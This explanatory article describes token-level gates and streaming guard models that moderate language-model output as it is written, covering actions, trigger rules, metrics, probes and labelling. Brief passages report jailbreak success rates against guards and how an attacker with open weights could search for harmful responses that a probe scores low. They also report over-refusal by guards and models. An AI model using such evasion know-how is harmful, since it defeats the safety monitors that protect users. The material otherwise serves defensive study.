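# Learned token-level gates for moderating text as a language model writes it

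## What does a token-level gate decide?

A token-level gate is a small trained component that checks a language model's output piece by piece as the model writes and picks an action for each piece: let it through, hide it, replace it, make it less likely, or end the response. Developers build gates for content moderation, which for a chat system mostly means keeping abuse and dangerous instructions away from users. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a paper on forecasting harm in unfinished text, most deployed guardrails instead inspect a prompt or a response only once it is complete.

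A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a twelve-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. The prefix is the prompt together with everything written so far. The generator is a model whose output some other component moderates.

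A language model passes the prefix through a stack of layers to produce next-token probabilities. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which reflects that token and the tokens before it. The probabilities come from the last layer's vectors, as a University of Washington lecture on language models explains. The model turns the vector at the current position into one raw score, or logit, per vocabulary token, then rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hidden states appeal to gate builders because they already carry context and the generator computes them anyway.

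Many products show users an answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* explains that the API by default finishes the whole output before sending it, while streaming lets an application print the beginning as the rest arrives. The guide warns that partial text may be harder to evaluate, and that moderation scores requested along with a response come only after the full output, when the user may already have read it. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for models that handle images as well as text, treats streaming as a change in the moderation task itself, since moderation has to keep pace with generation.

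*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026), a single-author company preprint, usefully distinguishes deciding that text breaks a policy from intervening before the text crosses the release boundary, after which it can't be recalled. Amazon's cloud service lets customers choose whether to check text before releasing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which holds back each chunk of text until a scan finishes, and an asynchronous mode, which sends chunks immediately and blocks only later ones if the scan finds a problem. The asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, presumably because the information is already on the screen.

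### The gate as a function

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, write a streaming guard as

$(r_t, a_t) = f(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the response up to step $t$, and $y_t$ the current token. The guard returns a judgement $r_t$ (safe or unsafe) and an action $a_t$ (continue or block). A token-level gate is the same kind of function with a longer menu:

$a_t = g(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$, with $a_t$ one of keep, redact, replace, reweight, stop.

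Many gates take the generator's hidden state at step $t$ as input instead of the text. This doesn't change the definition, because the generator computes that state from the same prefix and token.

Suppose a user asks how to take a painkiller after an operation, and the generator writes, "Take one tablet with food. If the pain returns early, double the dose. Keep the packet away from children." This is all ordinary leaflet advice except "double the dose", which could hurt someone. For simplicity, we treat that phrase as three tokens.

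Keep passes a token through unchanged, and a good gate would keep every token outside that phrase. Redact puts a marker in the token's place, so the user reads "If the pain returns early, [REDACTED] [REDACTED] [REDACTED]." Replace substitutes other words, perhaps "ask a pharmacist". Stop ends the response at "If the pain returns early," so the user never sees the harmless line about children.

Reweight acts slightly earlier than the rest, before the generator picks a token. After "early," the generator might give "double" a probability of 0.5 and "ask" 0.2. The gate lowers the probability of "double" until "ask" is more likely, which steers the sentence toward a different continuation. For reweighting, $y_t$ in the formula stands for a candidate token, and the gate may have to score many candidates at each step.

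The actions also differ in what they do to the generator, which is easy to overlook because the user sees only the screen.

| Action | What the reader sees | What the generator continues from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The token | The same token |
| Redact | A marker | The original token or the marker, depending on the design |
| Replace | The substitute | The original token or the substitute, depending on the design |
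| Reweight | A token drawn from altered probabilities | The same token |
| Stop | Nothing further | Nothing, since writing ends |

*HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) redacts single tokens. It shows the reader a marker but adds the original token to the generator's context. The generator therefore continues from "double the dose", and its next sentence could well be "Do this no more than once a day", which would let the reader guess much of what the marker covers. Adding the marker to the context instead would prevent this, but the generator would then be continuing from an incomplete sentence, which may make the rest of the answer worse.

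### Score, trigger rule, action

A token-level gate involves three design choices: a score, a trigger rule and an action. People usually don't distinguish them when they say that a gate "flagged" something. The score is a number attached to a token, such as an estimated probability that the token contributes to harm. The trigger rule determines from the scores whether to act, and the action is what the system then does.

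*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) separates scoring tokens from deciding how to act on the scores. Its Streaming Content Monitor is a model that follows a generator's output and can cut it off. The monitor computes a score for each token from a hidden representation, counts the token as harmful if the score reaches a threshold θ, and ends the response once it has counted *k* harmful tokens. Suppose "double", "the" and "dose" score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, and θ is 0.5. The response ends at "double" if *k* = 1 and at "dose" if *k* = 2. If *k* = 3, this phrase alone doesn't end it. The scores are the same in all three cases. A gate could also use the same scores and threshold to redact text instead of stopping the response.

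Commercial products also separate scoring from the decision to act, and let customers adjust that decision through settings. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter set to high strength blocks content even when its confidence in the detection is low. The customer can also turn off blocking, so that the filter records what it detects but lets the text through. This is an easy way to find false alarms before they affect users. The distinction also matters for interpreting research results, since a gate can miss a harmful answer either because its scorer is poor or because its trigger rule is too lax.

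### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless item that the gate flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Take 1,000 tokens, of which human labels mark 50 as harmful, and a gate that flags 60:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Gate flags it | 40 true positives | 20 false positives |
| Gate passes it | 10 false negatives | 930 true negatives |

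Hockenmaier's university course *CS447 Natural Language Processing* gives the standard formulas. Precision is true positives divided by all flagged tokens, here 40/60 or 0.67. Recall is true positives divided by all harmful tokens, 40/50 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.73, and it falls sharply if either one is low. Plain accuracy, the share of all tokens that the gate got right, would be 97%, but a gate that never flags anything would score 95%. Course material from UMass warns against accuracy for this reason whenever one class is much rarer than the other, as harmful tokens usually are.

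Whether precision is counted over tokens or responses matters as much as the formula. A false positive removes one word if the gate redacts, but the rest of the answer if the gate stops at the first flag. Token-level precision is therefore a poor guide to how many responses are damaged unless one also knows the trigger rule and the action.

### Gates beside the other safeguards

Refusal training adjusts the generator itself so that it declines harmful requests. Mei and colleagues object that this is all or nothing, and that models end up refusing to give basic public information about a medication because somebody might misuse it. The objection seems a little too strong, since training could in principle teach a generator to answer the safe part of a question. But training can't guarantee that any particular response will be safe, and if the generator writes "double the dose" anyway, refusal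 training includes no later step to remove it.

A prompt filter reads only the user's question. The question about the painkiller is innocent, so the filter passes it and does not check the response. In the training data that Li and colleagues assembled, 6,091 of the 18,768 responses to harmful prompts, about a third, are benign. Another 160 responses are harmful although their prompts are not. A perfect prompt filter would have blocked the 6,091 benign responses and let the 160 harmful ones through. Some of the benign responses are presumably refusals, so blocking them would lose little. The researchers drew on an existing dataset and an uncensored model, so these proportions can't be used to estimate rates in ordinary traffic.

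Full detection judges the response once it is complete. It has the most context of any method that reads the output, and it can catch "double the dose". But it returns a single verdict on the whole answer, so the service must either withhold the good advice with the bad or show both. If the text has already streamed, the verdict comes too late. Partial detection judges the response while the generator is still writing. *SentGuard* (2026), a guard that runs once per sentence, treats full and partial detection as different schedules, since a guard can run after every token, only after the last token, or at points in between. Running after every token gives the earliest warning but means judging the least complete text.

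A classifier trained for full detection performs worse when used for partial detection. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 1.5 billion parameters on complete responses, where it reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for benign and harmful responses) of 98.2%. When they ran the same kind of classifier on each growing prefix, macro F1 fell to 87.8%. Recall on harmful responses barely changed, from 98.3% to 98.7%, but precision dropped from 97.7% to 78.9%, so about one in five of the responses it flagged was harmless. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the gap between training on whole texts and judging fragments. Repeated checking probably contributes too, because a response of several hundred tokens gives the classifier several hundred chances to raise a false alarm. Their own monitor of the same size, trained with token labels for partial detection, reached a macro F1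 of 97.9%. All of these scores come from test data drawn from the same collection as the training data, which tends to raise a classifier's scores.

Wang and colleagues compared prompt filtering, full detection and token-level stopping more directly. They used small guards from one family, each with 0.6 billion parameters, to protect GPT-4o, and had GPT-5 judge the outcomes. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded 55.7% of the time against the guard that checked only the prompt, 30.3% against the guard that checked the prompt and the full response, and 17.2% against the token-level guard. On requests that sound dangerous but are not, the token-level guard over-refused in 28.4% of cases, the prompt-only guard in 26.2% and the full-response guard in 17.1%. This is roughly what one would expect if guards refuse more when they lack context. An 8-billion-parameter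 version of the token-level guard over-refused in only 11.4% of cases, so the higher rate is not inherent to working token by token. Jailbreaks succeeded against this larger version 24.0% of the time.

### Word lists and shifted vocabularies

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested two simpler ancestors of learned gates on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The first, a word filter, set the probability of every word on a blocklist of slurs and profanity to zero. The second, vocabulary shifting, was gentler. It learned from texts labelled toxic or non-toxic how strongly each token is associated with toxicity, then added a term $\beta W \cdot t$ to the logits at every step. Here $W$ holds those associations, $t$ encodes toxicity and non-toxicity, and $\beta$, set to 3, is the strength of the push towards non-toxic tokens.

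Neither the word filter nor vocabulary shifting reduced toxicity much. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 short continuations for each of 100,000 prompts and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. From non-toxic prompts, unmodified GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time, compared with 43% with the word filter and 39% with vocabulary shifting. From toxic prompts, the figures were 88%, 81% and 80%. The researchers caution that such detectors rely too heavily on swearwords and other surface cues. If anything, that bias should have favoured a method that deletes swearwords, which makes the small improvement less impressive.

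In the notation above, a blocklist is a gate whose decision depends only on $y_t$, not on the prefix. Vocabulary shifting also adjusts a given token by the same amount in every sentence. A sensible blocklist would not include any of the words in "double the dose", and banning "dose" would make answers about medicine worse. Banning the whole phrase would also block "never double the dose" and would miss "take two instead of one".

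Fixed patterns are still used in production because engineers can check exactly what they do. Frost's monitor blocks a response once two specified patterns have both appeared in the text. In all 101,653 test cases, it matched a slower reference version that rescans the whole text each time. Frost claims only that the monitor follows the declared patterns, and leaves paraphrase and context to learned guards.

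A learned gate can distinguish "never double the dose" from "double the dose" because "never" is already in the prefix when the model writes "double". But it can't use words the model hasn't written yet. Wang and colleagues give the example of "how to overdose", which a streaming guard may cut off at the last word even when the passage is about preventing overdoses.

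## What does the gate read, and what does it cost to run?

A gate can read the prefix either as text or as the hidden states that the generator computed while writing it. Reading text requires a separate language model, while a very small classifier, called a probe, may be enough for hidden states. This choice determines most of the compute needed to run the gate, and also which generators the gate can protect.

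### One verdict for every prefix

Both designs depend on causality, the property that a token's hidden state reflects only that token and the ones before it. When a causal model reaches token 600 of a response, it computes one new state from that token and what it stored for the first 599, and the earlier states don't change. A classifier applied at every position therefore classifies every prefix, although the model processes the response only once.

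Many older guards can't check a new token without reprocessing the earlier text. In an encoder such as RoBERTa, each token's state also depends on the tokens after it, so every new token changes all the states. A generative guard reads the text and then writes out a verdict, and it has to repeat both steps whenever more text arrives. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team simulated streaming with a generative guard by resubmitting the whole response so far after every 32 tokens. For a 1,024-token response, the guard has to process 16,896 tokens instead of 1,024. The team's streaming model took time roughly in proportion to the length of the response, and its speed advantage over the generative guard grew as responses got longer.

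A gate that uses *m* later tokens to judge each token delays the display by *m* tokens, unless the system shows tokens before they are judged. For example, a gate would need another token or two to tell "double the dose" from "double-check the label", and until then the system would have to hold back "double" or show it unjudged. A trigger rule can also require a delay. The streaming model Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, so the first of them is already on the screen unless the application holds one token back.

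### Two separate streaming models

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 language model with two classification heads on its last layer. One head classifies the user's prompt at its final token, and the other classifies the response at every token. Each head transforms the hidden state and produces two sets of probabilities, one over harm categories such as violence or self-harm and one over three severity levels (safe, controversial and unsafe). "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on a service's policy. It counts as unsafe in a strict deployment and safe in a loose one. The response head was trained on token labels derived automatically from labels for whole responses.

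The model comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects. Its average F1 over seven English response benchmarks was 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1 for the three sizes. That is two to three points below the team's generative guards of the same sizes, which see the complete response. The averages use whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark, a choice no service could make in advance. The choice of mode hardly affects the response scores, but it matters for prompts. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.0 in strict mode and 81.7 in loose mode on the ToxicChat prompt benchmark, but 85.9 in strict mode and 75.5 in loose mode on the Aegis prompt benchmark. The tables of streaming results list only F1, so they don't show how often the guard would cut off a harmless answer.

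The team also tested whether the guard flags unsafe content in the right place. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 responses, rather than the first unsafe token, because people agree poorly about individual tokens. The guard's first flag fell within the marked sentence in nearly 86% of the responses. Text that included a model's reasoning before its answer was harder. The guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about two-thirds of 569 such samples.

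Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a small guard with an even simpler head. They took Qwen3.5-0.8B, a causal model with 0.8 billion parameters, removed the parts that process images and predict the next token, and attached one linear layer to the final hidden state:

$p_t = \text{softmax}(W h_t + b)_{\text{unsafe}}$

Here $h_t$ holds 1,024 numbers and $W$ is a 2 × 1,024 matrix, so the head has only 2,050 parameters. The researchers trained the whole model along with the head. The guard reads a short statement of the policy, the prompt and the response, but scores only the response tokens. It fires if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row each score at least 0.70.

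After the first phase of training, on 478,532 responses, the guard seemed to judge the prompt rather than the response. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses contained any safe text before the harm began, so the guard could do well while ignoring the response. To test for this, the researchers built 332 matched pairs, each with one prompt, one response that becomes unsafe partway through and one that stays safe. The guard correctly fired on only the unsafe response in just 13.9% of pairs. It fired on both responses in 45.8% and on neither in 40.4%, and it never fired on the safe response alone. If it had been relying on the responses but misreading them, it would presumably have fired on only the safe one in at least a few pairs. On the unsafe responses, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm started.

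The second phase used 106,043 new responses modelled on the guard's mistakes. Every safe response was paired with an unsafe one to the same prompt, written by the same generator so that style wouldn't distinguish them. About half of the unsafe responses began with safe text. The researchers trained a copy of the guard on this data and released the average of the two sets of weights. In an earlier round, the corrected copy alone had scored below the original guard on benchmarks. But averaging undoes part of the correction. In another comparison from an earlier round, the equal average detected 47.6% of mid-response harms, compared with 72.6% for the corrected copy, while benchmark F1 was 81.0 for the average and 76.3 for the copy. A service that mainly wants to stop responses early might reasonably prefer the corrected copy despite its lower benchmark score.

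The released guard averages an F1 of 83.6 on six English benchmarks, compared with 72.8 after the first phase. Over all 12,347 responses together, its false positive rate is 14.3% and its false negative rate 19.5%, but both vary a great deal:

| Benchmark | Responses labelled unsafe | Safe responses flagged | Unsafe responses missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 50.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 96.4 |
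| SafeRLHF | 55.2% | 17.7% | 21.1% | 81.7 |
| BeaverTails | 57.4% | 18.3% | 19.4% | 83.0 |
| XSTest-Response | 17.5% | 5.4% | 6.4% | 85.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% | 27.0% | 7.9% | 83.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 4.9% | 30.1% | 71.9 |

When few responses are harmful, many of a guard's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. On WildGuardTest, the guard correctly flags about 197 harmful responses and wrongly flags about 69 harmless ones, so roughly a quarter of its alarms are false.

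On the same six benchmarks in strict mode, the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model averages 81.0. Lenin and colleagues present the 2.6-point difference as a lead over every open streaming guard, but the comparison favours their model because they chose its two thresholds on these benchmarks and built the second-phase data partly from its errors on them. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, the model scored 83.3. This check doesn't correct for the training data, which drew on errors from both halves. They excluded exact and near copies of test responses, so the guard didn't simply memorise answers. Still, the safest reading is that a 0.8-billion-parameter guard can roughly match one five times its size.

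A multilingual version reached an F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages, with a false positive rate of 6.1% and a false negative rate of 7.5%. In Hindi it missed 22.2% of harmful responses, compared with 4.6% in English. Its corrective data also came from failures on the test benchmark.

### Reading the generator's own states

HaloGuard's head is itself a linear probe. What makes HaloGuard expensive is the 0.8-billion-parameter model that computes the hidden states for the head to read. A probe on the generator avoids this expense. In its simplest form, it computes

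$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t^{(\ell)} + b)$

where $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the generator's hidden state at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With a hidden size of 4,096, common in models of about 8 billion parameters, the probe has 4,097 parameters. Each token takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, then one application of $\sigma$. Some gates replace $h_t$ with sparse autoencoder features, which re-express the state as a longer list of mostly zero values.

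Shu, Li and Xue (2026), in *Stop Early, Spend Less*, trained similar token-level probes. They report that a probe on a single middle layer reproduces most of a strong guard model's decisions and takes less than a millisecond to check each token. They describe it as a lightweight stand-in for the guard, optimised for latency rather than accuracy. Agreement with the guard is an imperfect measure of quality, because a probe that copied every decision, including the mistakes, would score perfectly.

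The deployment recipe covers which layer to probe and how often to run the probe. Probing every eighth token cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but can delay an alarm by up to seven tokens. A linear probe needs so little arithmetic that the saving doesn't seem to justify the delay. Probing less often makes more sense if each check has a fixed overhead, such as moving data off the graphics processor.

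The best layer differs between generators, so developers usually pick it by experiment. *TRACE* (2026), a method for assessing risk during generation, used a typical procedure. It trained one linear probe at each candidate layer to separate harmful from safe responses, measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation and kept the most accurate layer, preferring the earlier one in a tie. It did this separately for a Qwen, a Llama and an InternLM model. Each probe read the hidden state of the response's last retained token, usually at or near the end of the answer, so the chosen layer may not be the best one for judging how an answer begins.

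Linear probes can't remember earlier scores. They rely on the generator to carry forward any evidence of harm in its hidden states. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, argue that this is fragile, because the generator's states serve to predict the next token, not to recognise risk. Their gate, Kelp, therefore keeps a memory $s$ of its own. At each step it compresses the hidden state, computes a proposed new memory $\hat{s}_t$ from the result and the old memory, and mixes the two:

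$s'_t = (1 - z_t) \odot s_{t-1} + z_t \odot \hat{s}_t$

The entries of $z_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. A token with strong evidence of harm should push $z_t$ towards 1 and overwrite the memory, while an uninformative token should leave the memory mostly unchanged. Kelp then moves the memory slightly further in the direction it has just moved, and a linear layer turns the result into a score. In training, the size of this extra step is one divided by the response's length. During generation the length is not yet known, so Kelp uses 1/2,048 instead.

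The memory needs the right training to be useful for streaming. On the WildGuard data, replacing a simple classifier with the memory raised F1 from 0.24 to 0.84 when only the last token's score counted. When any single flagged token could stop the response, F1 rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. A training objective that discourages fluctuating scores raised the 0.51 to 0.83.

### Testing a probe on the model it protects

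A probe reads the internal states of one generator, so its test responses should ideally come from that generator. Most safety datasets contain text written by people or by older models. Li, Wu and colleagues built StreamGuardBench to fix this. They gave prompts from four safety datasets to open models from the Qwen, Llama and Intern families and obtained about 268,000 labelled prompt-response pairs, about 93% of them text only. They count ten generators, but only nine are distinct, because Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is listed both with the text models and with the models that also read images.

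Kimi-K2, a large language model, supplied most of the labels. In a trial on WildGuard's test set, it matched human judgement 97% of the time. The generators always chose the most probable token, but deployed chat systems usually sample tokens at random, so even these responses differ somewhat from what users would see.

The table gives Kelp's F1 on each generator when one flagged token is enough to reject the response. The first two datasets contain text prompts, and the last two combine text with images.

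| Generator | WildGuard | S-Eval | MMSafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.92 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.78 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.96 | – | – |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.77 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | – | – | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | – | – | 0.78 | 0.85 |
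| InternVL3-8B | – | – | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Kelp's results on images are much less convincing than its results on text. InternVL3-8B gave harmful answers to 147 of the 200 FigStep test prompts, so a gate that flagged every response would get an F1 of 0.85, almost the same as Kelp's 0.86. Several rival methods appear to have flagged everything. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, their reported scores of 0.710 on MMSafetyBench and 0.746 on FigStep match what flagging every response would give. Kelp's headline advantage of 15.61% in average F1 is therefore partly due to weak competing methods. On text, by contrast, flagging everything on WildGuard with Qwen3-8B would give an F1 of only 0.28.

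Training on the generator's own responses probably explains another part of the advantage. LlamaGuard3, a separate guard with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.56 on WildGuard as released. Fine-tuning it on StreamGuardBench raised its score to 0.89, above Kelp's 0.83. But on S-Eval, the fine-tuned guard scored 0.79 and Kelp scored 0.92.

The best evidence on false positives comes from a different test, which used the Streaming Content Monitor's data. With the one-token rule, Kelp wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign responses and missed 0.9% of harmful ones. The 7-billion-parameter version of the monitor, which requires several flagged tokens, wrongly flagged 2.3% and missed 2.8%. Kelp did not need token labels.

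### What a verdict costs

A rough rule is that a model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, leaving aside the extra work of looking back over a long prefix. That gives these estimates next to a generator of 8 billion parameters:

| Gate | Added parameters | Operations per token | Share of the generator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, hidden size 4,096 | 4,097 | about 8,000 | 0.00005% |
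| Kelp | 20 million | about 40 million | 0.25% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | about 1.6 billion | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, largest size | 8 billion | about 16 billion | 100% |

On one graphics processor, Qwen3-8B took 22.68 seconds to write 1,024 tokens without Kelp and 23.10 seconds with it. This 1.9% increase is about seven times what the arithmetic predicts, presumably because each of the many tiny computations takes time to start. The added time was about 0.4 ms per token over 1,024 tokens and 0.6 ms over 512. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the running time of probes with 12.6 million parameters as effectively negligible, because they run in under 1 ms alongside a much slower generator. Kelp's measurements suggest that a probe does slow generation slightly, though hardly enough to stop anyone from using one.

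HaloGuard's advertised time of 0.37 ms per token measures something different from Kelp's similar figure. The guard takes 23.7 ms to score one new token in each of 64 simultaneous responses, and 0.37 ms is that time divided by 64. The divided figure is the right one for working out how many processors a service has to buy, but a reader of any one response still waits 23.7 ms for each verdict. With a single response, the step takes 22.2 ms, about as long as Qwen3-8B took to write a token in the Kelp test, although the two tests used different hardware.

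The guard can score one token while the generator writes the next, so it slows the display only if it is slower than the generator. The latency tests in *Predict, Don't React* show that text then reaches a buffered reader at the guard's speed. Lenin and colleagues expect further optimisation to shorten the guard's scoring step considerably for single responses, but developers can speed up generators in the same way.

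A separate guard also spends compute on the prompt, which it has to process before it can judge the first word of the answer. A probe can reuse the states that the generator computed from the same prompt. Prompts account for the vast majority of the tokens Anthropic processes, which is partly why a post on its Alignment Science blog about safeguards that need less compute considers only methods that classify the prompt.

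### Access, retraining and blind spots

A probe needs access to the generator's hidden states, which a company that uses a model through an API normally doesn't have. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a standalone guard, makes this its main objection to probes and adds that probes can't screen a prompt before the generator processes it. A separate model needs only the text, so one copy can protect several generators, including closed ones.

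Developers also have to train a new probe for each generator, because the weights in $w$ refer to directions in one model's hidden states, and the same directions mean something else in another model. Training Kelp took only about an hour on 9,000 S-Eval examples. Collecting and labelling the new generator's responses takes more work, so Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether responses from other models would do. They trained a new Kelp for Qwen3-8B on the hidden states it produced while processing another model's text. Text from Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as Qwen3-8B's own, while text from Llama-3.1-8B worked noticeably worse, especially in streaming. A mixture of text from several models narrowed the gap. The researchers suspect that the gap comes from differences in tokenization and in how models phrase refusals.

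A separate guard may split text into different tokens than the generator does. For example, the generator might write "painkiller" as "pain" and "killer", while the guard's vocabulary has one token for the whole word. The guard then has to either read "pain" first and discard that state to read "painkiller", or wait until each word is complete. Guards from the same model family as the generator avoid this problem if they share its vocabulary, and probes avoid it altogether.

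The generator's hidden states may also hold information that the text doesn't, such as where a response is heading. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for dialogue that is harmful only by implication, is based on this idea. The generator computes these states from the prefix alone, so reading them doesn't break the causality constraint, but they also reflect the generator's own tendencies, which a separate guard can't access. On both of its balanced test sets, AERIC ranked harmful cases above harmless ones more reliably than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

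The same dependence gives a probe the generator's blind spots. If the generator hasn't learned that a slang term refers to a drug, its hidden states may contain nothing about drugs for the probe to find. Meyoyan and Del Corro, in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), trained probes of 100,000 to 35 million parameters that combine information from many tokens and layers, which helps only if the relevant signal is somewhere in the model. They warn that probes inherit biases and gaps from the underlying model, and that error rates may therefore differ between demographic groups. A separate guard has blind spots too, as HaloGuard's results in Hindi show, but they needn't be the same ones, so a service that runs both could use the guard to catch some of what the probe misses.

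Secrecy protects a probe only if the generator's weights are private. *Safety Beyond the Interface* counts it as an advantage that an attacker who sees only the text can't observe the states the probe reads. But every generator in StreamGuardBench is an open model, so anyone can download it, train a similar probe and look for harmful responses that score low.

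## What counts as a harmful token, and how are the labels made?

Developers often train token-level gates on responses in which every token is labeled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. A label of 1 can mean at least four things: the token belongs to a span that the gate should remove, the token contributes to the harm, the text up to this token is already harmful, or the response is likely to become harmful. A gate trained on one meaning can behave badly when its action requires another.

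### Four labels for one sentence

Suppose the generator writes, "If the pain returns early, double the dose and drink some water." If each word is one token, the labels are:

| Label | If the pain returns early, | double | the | dose | and drink some water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: part of a span to remove | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution: adds to the harm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefix: text so far is harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
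| Forecast: response likely to be harmful | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four labels agree on the first five words and on "dose", and disagree on everything else.

A removal label covers the phrase an editor would cut. That includes "the", since a gap between "double" and "dose" would hide nothing. The other labels are easier to define with a function $H$ that returns 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. For a prompt $x$ and a finished response $y$:

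- contribution: $c_t = H(x, y) - H(x, y_{\setminus t})$, where $y_{\setminus t}$ is the response without token $t$
- prefix: $s_t = H(x, y_{\le t})$
- forecast: $q_t = \Pr[H(x, y) = 1 \mid x, y_{\le t}]$

Deleting "double" or "dose" makes the sentence harmless, so both words contribute, but deleting "the" leaves "double dose", which is as bad as before. The prefix label stays at 0 on "double" because the sentence could still continue "double-check the label". It switches to 1 at "dose" and stays there through "water", since the bad advice is still in the text. The forecast is a probability, which the table rounds to 0 or 1, and it depends on which model writes the rest. If that model often gives reckless medical advice, the forecast might already be high at "early".

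Removal labels suit redaction and replacement. A redacting gate trained on prefix labels would show "double the" and hide "dose and drink some water", including the harmless advice to drink water. Prefix labels suit stopping, because the response has to end once the text is harmful, even if the next word is harmless. Forecast labels suit actions taken before the harm occurs, such as stopping early or reweighting the next token by an estimate of future safety. Contribution labels suit trigger rules that count harmful tokens, and could also be used to choose which word a replacing gate changes.

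Published definitions sometimes mix these meanings. Li and colleagues describe the score in their Streaming Content Monitor as a token's contribution to the harmfulness of the response, but their equation defines it as the probability of harm given the prompt and the text so far, which is a forecast. The two definitions give "water" different scores, because the word contributes nothing to the harm but the response is almost certainly harmful by that point.

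### What people mark

Online abuse researchers were labelling spans by hand before anyone needed to moderate streaming models. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) compares two of their datasets. For SemEval-2021 Toxic Spans, a research competition that used public comments from the Civil Comments collection, annotators highlighted the toxic word sequences. For HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, they highlighted the words that could justify a post's classification. The SemEval labels are close to removal labels, and the HateXplain labels are close to contribution labels. For example, a HateXplain annotator could reasonably highlight the name of the group under attack, although the name isn't toxic.

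*LaSEr-Edit* (2024), which proposes a method for editing faulty spans of text, gave annotators narrower instructions. They had to mark the "minimum necessary span", go by their immediate judgement and ignore how anyone might edit the sentence later. They could also skip ambiguous examples. This probably makes the labels more consistent, but a gate in use can't skip those examples.

Annotators agree only moderately about spans. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

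$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The lowest kappa for the SemEval spans was 0.55. To see what that means, suppose two people each mark 10 words in a 100-word text and have 6 of those words in common. They agree on 92 words (6 that both mark and 86 that neither marks), and chance alone would give 82, so kappa is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. Yet of the 14 words that at least one of them marked, they agree on fewer than half.

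More training doesn't necessarily make annotators agree. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which presents a dataset of toxic text, reports an agreement of 0.55 on spans after three rounds of annotator training. That figure is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, calculated to give partial credit for overlapping spans. *MUTEX* (2026), a study of toxic spans in Urdu, reports a much higher kappa of 0.82. Its annotators labelled each word as the beginning, inside or outside of a toxic phrase. In "John has a disgusting mindset", "disgusting" begins the toxic phrase and "mindset" is inside it. The two studies differ in language, material and scoring, so it's hard to say why agreement was so much higher in *MUTEX*. Nobody reported an agreement figure for HateXplain's spans.

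These datasets are also easier to label than a model's answers. The average toxic span in the SemEval data is 2.29 words long, according to *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), one of the competition entries. An insult often takes only two words, but harmful instructions can run for paragraphs and include many words that could be marked or left alone. The Qwen Team avoided token labels in its test of Qwen3Guard-Stream because agreement was low, though it gives no figure for that agreement. It also dropped responses with inconsistent annotations, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, so the guard's hit rate of nearly 86% applies only to cases where people could agree on where the harm began.

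### From characters to tokens

Annotation tools usually record a span as character positions, which developers then convert into token labels. In one comment from *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), a study of toxic comments in code reviews, the word "sucked" occupies characters 10 to 15. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can supply the character positions of every token, and the developer labels the tokens that fall in the span.

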